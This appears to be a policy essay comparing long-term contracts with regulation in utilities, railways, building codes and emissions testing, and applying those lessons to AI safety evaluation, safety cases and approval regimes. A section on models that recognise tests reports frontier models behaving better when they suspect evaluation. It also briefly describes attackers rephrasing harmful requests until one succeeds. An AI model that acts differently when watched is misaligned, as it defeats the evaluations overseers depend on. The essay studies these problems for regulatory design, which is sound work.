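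Meanwhile, the city loses its bargaining position. Before awarding the contract, it can choose among several bidders. Afterwards, the winner owns the network and employs the people who know how it works, so replacing the company would be slow and expensive. This lock-in lets the company ask for better terms than it bid, which economists call opportunism, or a hold-up.

Williamson's example was Oakland, California, which invited bids in 1970 for a cable television system. The city offered the franchise to the company that bid the lowest monthly fee for basic service and left the price of additional channels for later agreement. The contract ran for 15 years, set damages for late construction and allowed the city to terminate it if the company missed its deadlines.

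These safeguards didn't help much. The simple bidding rule encouraged a misleading bid, and the city and the company then argued over price, quality and timing. Oakland was unable or unwilling to take over the system and give it to another operator. Williamson concluded that the city could either regulate the company or put up with a monopoly.

Goldberg went further and treated regulation itself as a long-term contract between a utility and its customers. Like a constitution, such a contract establishes how the parties will settle future questions rather than trying to answer them all in advance. "The problems are intrinsic to the service," he wrote, "not to the act of regulation itself." On this view, a city that replaces its regulator with a contract still has the same problems, and the choice is whether courts or a regulator should deal with them.

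Oakland may have been unusually unlucky. Robin Prager studied 92 Massachusetts communities that awarded cable franchises between 1973 and 1981 and found that most attracted adequate competition and that winners did not systematically break their promises. In her later survey of 221 communities across the country, most were satisfied, though over a fifth reported major disputes, construction delays, mediocre quality or other problems. Mark Zupan found that incumbents didn't seem to exploit their position very much, although only 7 of 3,516 communities had changed operator at renewal, which suggests lock-in. When he compared 59 renewed franchises with 66 new ones, they differed significantly on only two of six terms. He attributed this partly to penalty clauses and to operators' concern for their reputations.

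Crocker and Masten object that these studies judged franchises on their own instead of comparing them with regulation of the same service. Cities may also have used franchises mostly where they were likely to work.

The older history is less favourable to contracts. George Priest found that for most of the nineteenth century, US cities used franchises for gas, water, electricity and street railways, with terms that were typically 20 to 30 years. Cities had trouble specifying the service, adapting the agreements and checking compliance. They tried more detailed contracts, but these also failed, so they wrote general ones that council subcommittees or boards of arbitrators administered. By the time states set up utility commissions in the early 1900s, many cities already had something close to a regulator.

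### When the government breaks the bargain

Governments can also be opportunistic once a utility has invested. Spiller (2011), in *Transaction Cost Regulation*, explains that a utility will keep operating as long as its revenue covers its running costs, even if it never recovers the money it spent on the network. Suppose a water company needs $20 a month from each household, $12 to pay for the pipes and $8 to run them. Once the pipes are in the ground, a mayor facing an election could cut the price to $9 and the company would still supply water.

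San Francisco agreed in 1882 to pay its water company $2.50 a month for each fire hydrant and raised this to $5 in 1895, in return for investment in larger pipes and a longer network. From 1898, after the company had invested, the city cut the payment in stages to $1.75. In Argentina, the province of Tucumán granted a water concession in 1995 and terminated it two years later, after using regulatory decisions, decrees and press releases to try to force prices down.

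Investors who expect this treatment may refuse to build or may demand a higher return. They may also spend as little as possible on maintenance, which matters for safety as well as service. A contract can protect investors if courts will enforce it, and so can a regulator whose powers have firm legal limits.

### Renegotiation in Latin America

The largest body of evidence on how such contracts fare comes from Latin America and the Caribbean, where governments granted hundreds of concessions in the 1980s and 1990s. Guasch (2013), in a World Bank book first published in 2004, compiled data on more than 1,000 of them, covering 1985 to 2000. He counted a concession as renegotiated if its terms changed significantly in a way the contract had not provided for, so scheduled price reviews did not count.

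The parties renegotiated 30% of the concessions, or 41.5% excluding telecommunications. The rate was 55% in transport and 74% in water and sanitation, but only about 10% in electricity. On average, the first change came 2.2 years after the award, in contracts meant to last 15 to 30 years.

Operators requested 61% of the renegotiations, governments requested 26%, and the two jointly requested the rest. The outcomes usually favoured the operator. Prices rose in 62% of cases and fell in 19%, and 69% of renegotiations delayed the operator's investment obligations. Price changes were more evenly split in GI Hub's study of 146 infrastructure projects in several regions, which found 13 renegotiations that raised prices and 10 that lowered them, including six in Brazil.

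Guasch also compared renegotiation rates for different kinds of concession:

| Feature compared | Share renegotiated | Alternative | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory body in existence | 17% | No regulatory body | 61% |
| Regulatory rules in a law | 17% | Regulatory rules in the contract | 40% |
| Contract sets performance indicators | 18% | Contract sets investment requirements | 70% |
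| Bilateral negotiation (without telecoms) | 8% | Competitive bidding (without telecoms) | 46% |

The gap in renegotiation rates between concessions with and without a regulator is large, but the rates are not adjusted for other ways the two groups may differ. For example, telecommunications companies hardly ever renegotiated. If most of them had a regulator, part of the gap comes from the industry rather than the regulator.

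The low renegotiation rate in the last row isn't necessarily a good sign. Guasch suggests that operators that negotiated privately with a government seldom came back for better terms because they had obtained very good ones at the start. In an auction, a company that expects to renegotiate can bid an unrealistically low price, win, and then ask for more. The auction then selects the firm best at renegotiating, which may not be the firm best at running a water system.

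Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, tried to separate these influences. They used 307 transport and water concessions from five countries, of which 162 had been renegotiated, after an average of 3.5 years. In their basic model, a firm signs before it knows its own costs. With probability 1 − ν it turns out to be a high-cost firm, which would lose money under the contract and wants to change it. The government holds the firm to the contract with probability θπ(x), where π(x) rises with x, the amount spent on enforcement, and θ is higher in countries with better institutions. Leaving out economic shocks, the probability of renegotiation is

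(1 − ν)(1 − θπ(x)).

Suppose 60% of firms have high costs and θ is 0.8. If π is 0.25, the probability of renegotiation is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2), or 48%. If better enforcement raises π to 0.75, the probability of renegotiation falls to 24%. The government can therefore halve the number of renegotiations without choosing better firms or writing a better contract.

Their statistical analysis accounted for contract terms, economic shocks and the quality of each country's institutions. Because a government that expects trouble may choose different terms, the researchers predicted each contract's terms from those that were common in other countries at the time. This works only if the terms used abroad had no other connection with whether the contract was renegotiated. They found that having a regulator in place when the contract was awarded made renegotiation less likely, whether the firm or the government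 started it. An experienced and independent regulator was especially important where governance was weak and the risk of political expropriation was high.

Renegotiation remained common as governments gained experience. *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) puts the renegotiation rate at 78% in transport and 87% in water, usually within a year of the award. It notes that no official data exist, so the figures are uncertain. Governments had cancelled only about 5% of projects, which suggests that they found it easier to agree to new terms than to let an operator leave. Peru, Chile, Colombia and Mexico changed their laws between 2008 and 2012, and the new rules included a ban on renegotiation for at least the first three years.

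### A contract with a regulator to run it

Many Latin American governments used a contract and a regulator together in electricity distribution. *Regulation by Contract* (Bakovic, Tenenbaum and Woolf, 2003) examined this approach for the World Bank, which had been advising developing countries since 1993 to set up independent regulators. Investors complained that the new regulators broke commitments and nearly always sided with consumers, and some wanted detailed contracts instead.

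The contracts in the study set out in advance how a distribution company's prices will be calculated over several years. The company passes on to customers the full cost of things it can't control, such as taxes and most power purchases. For costs it can control, the amount it can charge rises with a price index, less an efficiency target. For example, a distributor might buy power for $60 per megawatt-hour and have other costs of $40. If power costs $70 the next year, general prices rise by 5%, and the contract requires a 2% efficiency gain, the new price is 70 + (40 × 1.03), or $111.20. A regulator still checks the figures and applies the formula, but it can't choose a lower price because it would be more popular.

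More than 60 privatisations of electricity distribution in Latin America used some version of this arrangement over about 15 years, and the study considers them generally successful. Brazil was the main exception. Its contracts were vague about how prices would be set, and companies could not be sure of recovering what they paid for power. Even where they could pass these costs on, the permitted prices were low. Power purchases usually make up 50% to 80% of a distributor's costs, so a company that cannot recover that money may go bankrupt. Companies also collected revenue in Brazilian currency but owed money in dollars, which became a serious problem when the Brazilian currency fell.

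The other weaknesses were legal and political. Argentina, Bolivia, Chile and Peru had put the main principles of their contracts into electricity laws, while Brazil relied more on individual concession agreements and had an uncertain legal framework. The study also lists a lack of respect for contracts among the weaknesses. When Brazil rationed electricity in 2001, the US company AES, which owned the distributor in São Paulo, had to ask customers to use less electricity.

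Bakovic and colleagues call the choice between a contract and a commission a "false dichotomy". They argue that a government needs an independent regulator either way, and that the real choice is how much discretion to give the regulator. They recommend little discretion, at least in the first years after privatisation, because political pressure tends to overwhelm a new regulator that has only general principles to rely on. They also insist that the highest political authorities must agree to the contract, since a regulator can't keep promises that the government doesn't support.

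The study compared countries' experiences rather than running a statistical test, and success mostly meant that private companies invested and stayed. A contract could meet that standard and still protect the public poorly. The study warns that consumers must not become "the forgotten third party" to the agreement.

### When contracts suit and when discretion does

José Gómez-Ibáñez, a Harvard scholar of infrastructure policy, leans towards contracts in *Regulating Infrastructure*. He argues that they can protect both customers and suppliers better than a regulator with wide discretion, and let the two sides tailor the service to their needs. He compares public ownership, concessions, licences overseen by a regulator with discretion, and ordinary private contracts under general law, using cases ranging from Sri Lanka's buses to British water.

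A long concession gives both sides stability. This is valuable when they can describe the service in advance and the company has to invest heavily before earning anything, but it becomes a burden when circumstances change. A regulator with discretion can respond to change, but interest groups may gain control of it. The political scientist Mark Thatcher reviewed a book that ranked public ownership worst and private contracts best, and thought its cases did not support that ranking (*Services tailored to the utility of all*, Times Higher Education, 2004). Sri Lanka's publicly owned buses, for instance, did well in the late 1950s and 1960s. Thatcher also argued that every arrangement weakens over time, so none stays best.

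How well a regulator works also depends on the country's institutions. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telecommunications in several countries, in work that Crocker and Masten summarise. Private companies kept investing only where there were limits on regulators, limits on changes to the regulatory system, and courts or other bodies that enforced both. Countries without these protections did better with specific licences, which are harder to change. The United States has these protections, so a commission there could offer both flexibility and commitment.

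### Britain's railways up to Hatfield

Most of this evidence is about prices and investment, but Britain's railways provide a case about safety. In the mid-1990s the government broke up the national railway and sold it. A company called Railtrack owned the track and signals and hired contractors to maintain the track, while other companies ran the trains under franchises. A Rail Regulator oversaw Railtrack's charges, while the Railway Inspectorate, part of the Health and Safety Executive, oversaw safety.

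Under its contracts with the train companies, Railtrack paid compensation when faults in its track or signals caused more delay than an agreed benchmark, and earned a bonus when they caused less. The payments did not depend on the condition of its thousands of miles of rail, which is harder to measure than delay. The usual precaution on a damaged section of track is to slow the trains down. Doing so could cost Railtrack money immediately, whereas leaving the speed limit alone cost nothing unless the rail broke.

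On 17 October 2000, an express train derailed near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring more than seventy. A rail had shattered because of fatigue cracks that the maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had known about for months. Replacement rail was lying beside the track, but nobody had installed it or ordered trains to slow down.

The Railway Inspectorate relied heavily on inspections of a sample of sites and on Railtrack's "safety case", a document in which the company described its risks and how it would control them. The Inspectorate could see that broken rails were becoming more common across the network, and the Rail Regulator had challenged Railtrack about this in 1999. But neither could tell from national totals that one particular curve was about to fail.

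An independent investigation board concluded in 2006 that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail properly, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. A court had already fined Balfour Beatty £10 million, which appeal judges reduced to £7.5 million, and Railtrack's successor £3.5 million, but manslaughter charges failed.

Lord Cullen's public inquiry into an earlier accident, the Ladbroke Grove collision of 1999, was more critical of the safety regulator. The collision killed 31 people after a driver passed a red signal. Other drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years, but the inspectors were too slow to act on this warning and did not press Railtrack hard enough to fix the problem. Before the Hatfield accident, only the companies had a specific warning.

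After the Hatfield crash, Railtrack imposed hundreds of emergency speed restrictions because it didn't know how many other rails had similar cracks. The cost of the disruption and repairs helped push the company into insolvency a year later. Gómez-Ibáñez counts this bankruptcy among the failures that raised doubts about privatisation.

The delay payments gave Railtrack a reason to avoid slowing trains, but bad inspection and poor supervision of the contractor could have caused the derailment without them, so their contribution is hard to judge. Fatal train accidents overall did not become more frequent after privatisation. Times Higher Education's reviewer blamed the wider design, in which the government split up the network while also increasing services, cutting subsidies and creating several regulators. Britain later recombined some of what it had separated. By 2009, one office handled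 both economic regulation and safety on the railways, according to *The Regulatory and Institutional Dimension of Infrastructure Services* (Stern, 2009).

### How much of this applies to AI developers

AI developers differ from utilities in ways that weaken some of these lessons and strengthen others. Spiller defines utilities as businesses that combine widespread consumption, large economies of scale, and investments that have little value in any other use. Millions of people use the leading AI models, and the cost of training limits how many companies can build them. But developers' investments are much less tied to one place or buyer. A water company can't move its pipes to another city. A developer can't recover the money it spent on training a model either, but if a government cuts what it pays, the developer can sell the same model to someone else.

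This removes much of the reason for very long contracts. It also weakens the World Bank study's argument for giving a regulator little discretion, which rests largely on investors' fear that the regulator will hold prices down after they have built the network. An AI safety regulator wouldn't set prices. Stern points out that economic regulators must ensure that investors earn enough to keep investing, while regulators of food safety, the environment and workplace safety have no equivalent task. An AI regulator could still badly damage an investment, for example by banning a model that a developer has just paid to train. Developers can therefore reasonably ask for clear procedures, but not for a formula that fixes every decision for years.

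A complete contract is even harder to write for AI. When Williamson compared contracts with regulation, he considered, among other things, how developed the technology was and how uncertain demand was. An electricity distributor delivers much the same product every year, and an inspector can count the hours of interruption. A safety clause an agency wrote for chatbots would probably have missed many of the risks of AI agents. With a short contract, the agency could update the clause at each renewal but would have to bargain again each time.

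The agency's bargaining position would then depend on whether it could change supplier. Guasch thinks renegotiation was rarer in telecommunications and energy partly because governments could turn to other operators. Similarly, an agency that can switch between several developers' models can insist on its safety terms. If it has built its software and trained its staff around one model, that model's developer has the kind of bargaining power Oakland's cable company had. An agency that wants to enforce safety terms should keep a second supplier ready, even if that costs more.

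Renegotiation may be more dangerous for safety terms than for prices. Households notice when their water bills go up, but if an agency agreed to drop a testing requirement in return for earlier delivery, the people at risk might never find out, and they would have no part in the negotiation. A legislature can also weaken a statute, but it usually has to do so in public. This is a good reason to put the most important duties in a law and leave details that concern only the buyer to the contract. Concessions whose rules were in a law were renegotiated less often, which is consistent with this advice, though the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the concessions.

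The evidence for having a regulator in place before awarding a contract also seems relevant to AI, because it concerns enforcement more than pipes or prices. A government that signs safety terms with a developer and only later looks for people who can check them will start in a weak position. But Guasch and his co-authors measured whether contracts survived, not whether anyone was safer, and a badly designed safety duty could survive for thirty years.

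Bakovic and colleagues describe a widely accepted principle that a contract should assign each risk to the party that can manage it at the lowest cost. For AI, this would make the developer responsible for protecting a model's weights from theft, the agency responsible for which of its employees can use the model, and an integrator responsible for what its own application allows the model to do. Dividing responsibility this way can leave gaps between companies, as the Hatfield rail crash showed. Railtrack could hire a contractor to inspect the rails, but it still had to know whether the contractor was doing the job.

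Software contracts often penalise a supplier when its service is unavailable, which closely parallels the delay payments. Suppose a developer notices an AI agent behaving strangely and wants to take it offline for two days to investigate. If the contract treats those days like any other outage, the developer has the same reason to leave the agent running as Railtrack had for not lowering the speed limit. The agency could exempt safety shutdowns from the penalty, provided that the developer reports the reason for each one. Without that requirement, developers would be tempted to describe ordinary breakdowns as precautions.

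## Writing a safety target that can be measured

The drafter of a safety target for an AI developer, in a contract or a statute, faces the same difficulty as the drafters of Railtrack's contracts, because what is easy to measure may not be what matters most for safety. The drafter can tell the developer what to do or what result to reach, or require it to write and follow its own plan.

### Means, results and plans

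*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) links each of these options to a stage of a firm's work. Technology-based regulation prescribes the equipment a firm uses or the steps it takes. Performance-based regulation prescribes the result. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to identify its own hazards and decide how to control them.

To prevent the theft of a model's weights, a technology-based rule could require the developer to keep them on machines with no internet connection. A performance-based rule would instead penalise any theft. A management-based rule would require the developer to work out how a thief might get in, choose defences and check that they work.

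Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best choice depends mainly on how costly it is for the government to measure the result, and on how much firms and their technology vary:

| | Similar firms, stable technology | Varied firms or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Result cheap to measure | Prescribe means or results | Prescribe results |
| Result costly to measure | Prescribe means | Require a plan |

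If the government can measure the result cheaply, it can leave the method to the firms, which usually know more about their own operations. If all firms work in similar ways, it can find a good method once and require them all to use it. When it can do neither, it can at least make firms think about the problem and check that they have done so.

In US meat inspection, for example, federal inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing and identify the points where they could control them. At each point, the plant sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, monitors it, keeps records, and decides in advance what to do if a reading falls outside the limit. The department can read the plan and take its own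 samples, but the plant can start using the plan without the department's approval.

A plan does little good if the firm can ignore it. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but does not require them to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that help the public unless the regulator can make them take both planning and implementation seriously.

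Frontier AI mostly fits the conditions for requiring a plan, because the technology changes quickly and the worst results are very hard to measure, but some parts of the work are more settled. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a 2002 workshop that Harvard's Regulatory Policy Program held with officials from a dozen agencies. One suggestion there was to prescribe the design when the risk is high and existing technology works well. Encrypting stored weights might qualify, but nobody has comparable confidence in any method of keeping AI agents within their limits.

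A required result can also be loose or tight. One example from the workshop is a rule about plants beside a railway. A loose version requires that vegetation not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, and a tight version requires it to stay at least three feet from the track. An inspector can enforce the tight version by measuring the distance, but three feet might be too little on a dry hillside. The loose version covers the hillside, provided that the inspector can recognise a fire hazard and is willing to argue with the railway about it.

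There is little evidence on which type of rule works best. Coglianese and Nash looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other types of rule and found none. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, still described the reasons for using performance standards as "largely theoretical and conjectural". Researchers do have several detailed cases, including some expensive failures.

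### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect on 1 January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency in the industry. The new law set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders decide how to achieve them.

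*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes how the system checked compliance. A builder could get a certificate from the local authority or from a private certifier, whose certificate the authority had to accept. The law specified no inspections during construction. A new national body, the Building Industry Authority, approved the certifiers and was supposed to work out how they should verify that a building met the code.

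From the mid-1990s, water began leaking into new timber-framed houses and apartment blocks in New Zealand, many of which had seamless synthetic cladding. Timber decayed, mould grew, and some buildings became structurally unsound. *Weathertight homes*, a case study by New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), cites a 2009 estimate of NZ$11.3 billion in costs for about 42,000 buildings.

An official inquiry found that the code had no performance objective for providing shelter and little detail about keeping out moisture. There was no approved method of making a wall weathertight and no adequate system for certifying products like the cladding. A certifier assessing an unfamiliar wall therefore had no number to check and no approved method for comparison, and many certifiers were badly trained. Developers could also choose to build where the local authority was lenient, or avoid the authority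 by hiring a private certifier. May describes the outcome as a race to the bottom in approval standards. Owners later sued local councils. Insurers stopped covering certifiers, and many certifiers lost their work because the law required them to have insurance.

Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) note in *Weathertight buildings* that many people see this as the classic example of how not to use performance-based regulation. But MBIE blames the end of the apprenticeship system, a fashion for Mediterranean-style houses and a building boom as well as the code. Both official inquiries that May discusses supported keeping the performance-based approach. A precise moisture limit would not have helped much if nobody had inspected the walls.

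A vague target leaves whoever assesses compliance to decide what counts as safe. If a law or contract requires only that a model be "reasonably safe", the assessor's skill and independence matter more than the wording. New Zealand gave the job of assessing buildings to people who couldn't do it, and let builders choose among them.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

US limits on diesel engine emissions were much more precise, with a number for each pollutant and a laboratory test to check it, but manufacturers found ways around them too.

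The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes an early case involving truck engines in the 1990s. The laboratory test measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to improve responsiveness, even though this increased emissions. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued the leading manufacturers in 1998 and that they agreed to pay $83 million. This was the largest enforcement settlement the agency had collected until then.

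Volkswagen's cars were tested for emissions on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. The company's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the emissions controls fully on. In ordinary driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, a carmaker might want to do this because one of the available controls is a trap that uses diesel fuel to clean itself, which reduces fuel economy and engine performance.

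The deception lasted seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on the road, and the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. A $14.7 billion judgment followed. The record 1998 settlement had evidently not deterred the company, perhaps because it thought it would not be caught.

Volkswagen knew when the test was happening, so it could meet the limit then and ignore it the rest of the time. A lower limit would not have fixed this. Measurement in ordinary use exposed the cheating, and the European Union added an on-road test in 2017. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* also warns of firms "teaching to the test", or satisfying the letter of a standard at the expense of its purpose. This can happen without fraud, as with the schoolteachers whose pay depended on test scores.

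### How many clean trials are enough

The closest equivalent of the emissions test for AI is an evaluation, a set of tasks with a method of scoring the model's responses. A contract could require a model to refuse at least 99.9% of the requests for help with weapons in a named evaluation. This target is precise and fairly cheap to check. But *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that such tests can mislead, for instance when the test questions were in the model's training data.

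There is also a statistical limit, which applies even if everyone is honest. Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives **p ≈ 3/n**.

(The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.)

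A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if they see one failure. Even that rate may not be low enough, because a model that handles 100 million similar requests a day could still fail 100 times a day.

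Three million trials are feasible when a computer can grade the answers. If a biologist has to spend ten minutes judging whether each answer would help someone make a weapon, grading them all would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

The trials may not be independent, either. Suppose testers write 3,000 questions and reword each one a thousand times to get their three million trials. If rewording never changes the outcome, they have only 3,000 independent trials and can rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000.

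Setting a measurable target for deliberate misuse is even harder, because the calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. An attacker instead keeps trying new disguises for a harmful request until one works. A model that refuses all but one in a million disguised requests is still unsafe if an attacker can find that one and reuse it.

### Models that recognise a test

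Carpenter and Ezell mentioned a concern in 2024 that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported evidence of this. Several frontier models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test, and in some experiments they misbehaved less often when they wrote this.

This alone doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, since an obviously artificial scenario might also be an easy one. Researchers therefore intervened directly, for example by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. In some experiments, the models then misbehaved more often. The size of the effect varied between models and tests. It is also hard to tell how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

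The effect could badly weaken the statistical result. Suppose a model passes three million trials but recognises 90% of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300,000 trials provide information about its behaviour in ordinary use, so the upper limit on its failure rate there rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no information about its behaviour in ordinary use.

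Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the emissions test, but an AI model could learn to distinguish tests from real use during training without anyone at the developer intending it. A clause that forbids deliberate cheating would therefore not be enough. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. They can also sample what the model does for real users, which is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. But this raises privacy problems and usually has to wait until the developer has released the model.

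### Incident rates and capability thresholds

A target could instead limit the number of serious incidents. This avoids artificial tests, but a regulator can learn little from rare incidents about how careful a developer is. In the earlier example, safety effort reduced the yearly probability of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. A careless developer would still have an 82% chance of going ten years without a serious failure, compared with 90% for a careful one, so a regulator could hardly tell them apart from their incident records.

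A regulator could get answers faster by measuring more frequent events, such as the times an AI agent tried to exceed its limits and a safeguard stopped it. But interpreting these near misses requires knowing how they relate to disasters. Coglianese and Nash describe a similar problem with pollution, where regulators must understand how emissions affect health to set the right limit. A developer that reports more near misses than its rivals might have a more dangerous model or just better monitoring.

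Another option is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a duty to add safeguards. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer would have to protect its weights more strongly and restrict who can use it. The threshold depends on what the model can do rather than how often it causes harm, so testers can investigate it without waiting for an accident. They may still miss an ability, even after many tests, because a model that repeatedly fails a task might succeed with better instructions or tools.

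*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests a safety margin for improvements made after a model is assessed. In its sketch of an assessment, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for further training with more than 10% of the computing power used in the original training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to assess the model again. Somebody still has to explain why models below the threshold are safe enough.

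### Safety cases

A safety case, like the one Railtrack had to write, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, the arguments that the system meets that objective, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reviewer treats the system as unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The developer has to explain why its practices make the system safe enough, so following a list of recommended practices is not sufficient.

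One example objective is that the probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event, so the developer has to argue indirectly. It might claim that the model has none of the abilities that could plausibly cause such an event, citing test results, reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and forecasts of how much users could improve it.

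Each step of that argument could be wrong. One participant in the Washington workshop worried that relying on predictions would lead firms into "legitimate self-delusion", in which they read their own data as favourably as possible. Some safety engineers have criticised safety cases for giving false assurance, because a good one is difficult to write and review. Railtrack's safety case did not prevent the Hatfield crash. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do.

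Safety cases are more flexible than specific rules and make the developer responsible for finding good methods, but they are more expensive to review, less consistent and harder for outsiders to scrutinise. Buhl and colleagues think they suit an industry in which rules are hard to write and quickly become outdated, firms know much more than the regulator, and there are only a few firms, which can all afford the work. They think most of these conditions are likely to hold for frontier AI. But they say nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance about future systems with much more dangerous capabilities, so requiring a safety case for those systems would not by itself produce a sound one.

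### Principles and rules

A related choice is how specific the legal duty should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities using a named procedure. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles and give developers more certainty, but they adapt less well, become outdated and encourage box-ticking.

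Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties supervise developers closely, and urgently building regulators' expertise. They think the system should probably rely more on rules over time. They say this advice rests on several assumptions, including that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They say that if these assumptions are wrong, a government might do better with more rules from the start.

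New Zealand's experience casts doubt on the assumption about judging. Its code also combined broad principles with freedom to innovate, and its certifiers turned out to be bad judges. The proposal for AI differs because it includes close supervision and a rapid increase in expertise. A legislature that adopted the principles but didn't fund the supervision would repeat New Zealand's mistake. Until the regulator has that expertise, a few crude rules that it can check, such as limits on who may access the weights, may be safer than a good principle that it can't apply.

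### Approval before release

Some people want a stronger system modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, recommended a system like this for AI to Congress in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, which they define as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step.

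The two parts strengthen each other. The regulator probably demands more evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. A drug company also earns most of its profit from new products, so it has reason to stay on good terms with a regulator it will soon need again.

Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why this would be harder with AI:

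- A drug is a particular molecule. A developer or customer can change a model's behaviour with further training or new tools, and it isn't clear how much change makes a new product that needs approval.
- A failed drug sits on a shelf and harms nobody. Someone could steal a model before the developer has applied to release it, so approval might have to come before training.
- Doctors know to look for liver damage and can estimate its probability. Nobody has a comparable list of what a frontier model could do, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. US regulators stress-tested financial institutions before 2008 but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.
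- The regulator has to know that development is happening, including in countries with weaker rules.

Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish their tests. Companies had promised to do 85 studies after the agency approved their drugs in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

Carpenter and Ezell also answer their own objections. Frontier training needs so much computing power that a regulator might be able to detect it, and the small number of companies makes oversight easier. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The United States began in 1906 with powers to remove products already on the market, added review before sale in the 1930s, and did not require proof that drugs work until 1962. Competition between countries did not always weaken drug regulation, since Europe, which once had easier standards, moved towards the stricter American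 ones. A government could likewise start with reporting duties for AI and add a veto as testing improves.

Another reply is that drug approval has never required proof that rare harms won't happen. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a particular side effect, the 3/n rule excludes only rates above about one in 1,000. Regulators approve such drugs and watch for rarer effects afterwards. This works because side effects usually harm patients one at a time, so the regulator can withdraw the drug before many people suffer. It would also work for AI failures that harm people one at a time. But a catastrophe may leave no chance to learn from the first case, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that this is a problem for any plan to build up regulation gradually.

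### What changes with the instrument

A contract drafter and a regulator have to do the same arithmetic, and a model that recognises tests could mislead either of them. But the drafter's task is usually easier, because the agency knows what it is buying the model for. A pensions office that wants a model to answer questions about pensions can write tests from its own records and check a sample of real conversations. The safety case can exclude everything the office won't let the model do. A regulator has to consider every use, including by people who want to cause harm.

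A regulator can collect more data than a single agency can. An agency with 30,000 clean conversations a year can rule out only failure rates above one in 10,000. If a regulator obtained that many from each of 100 customers of the same model, it would have three million. But as Carpenter and Ezell point out, combining data makes sense only when the systems are similar enough, and customers may have modified theirs.

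Vague wording is riskier in a contract. If the parties disagree about what "reasonably safe" means, they may end up in court, and bidders may charge more to cover that risk. This pushes drafters towards a precise test, which the developer then knows for the whole life of the contract. A regulator with the right powers can keep a broad principle like "reasonably safe" in the law and change the tests whenever they stop being useful, or run them without warning. A buyer can reserve the right to choose new tests later, but the developer has to agree and will probably want limits.

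The burden of proof matters even more. Suppose the target is a failure rate below one in a million, and a model has completed 300,000 trials without a failure. This result doesn't show whether the model meets the target. The developer fails if it has to prove the model is safe, but is free to release the model if the regulator has to prove danger before it can act. Coglianese lists the burden of proof among the features that distinguish performance-based rules from one another. For rare harms, it may decide the outcome more often than the numerical target does.

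A buyer who doubts that a product meets the safety target can decline to buy it. A regulator that blocks a product can usually expect to defend its decision in court, so the legislature needs to say in advance who must prove what. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whether the requirement comes from a contract or a regulator. According to Buhl and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses a plant, and the Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it acquires.

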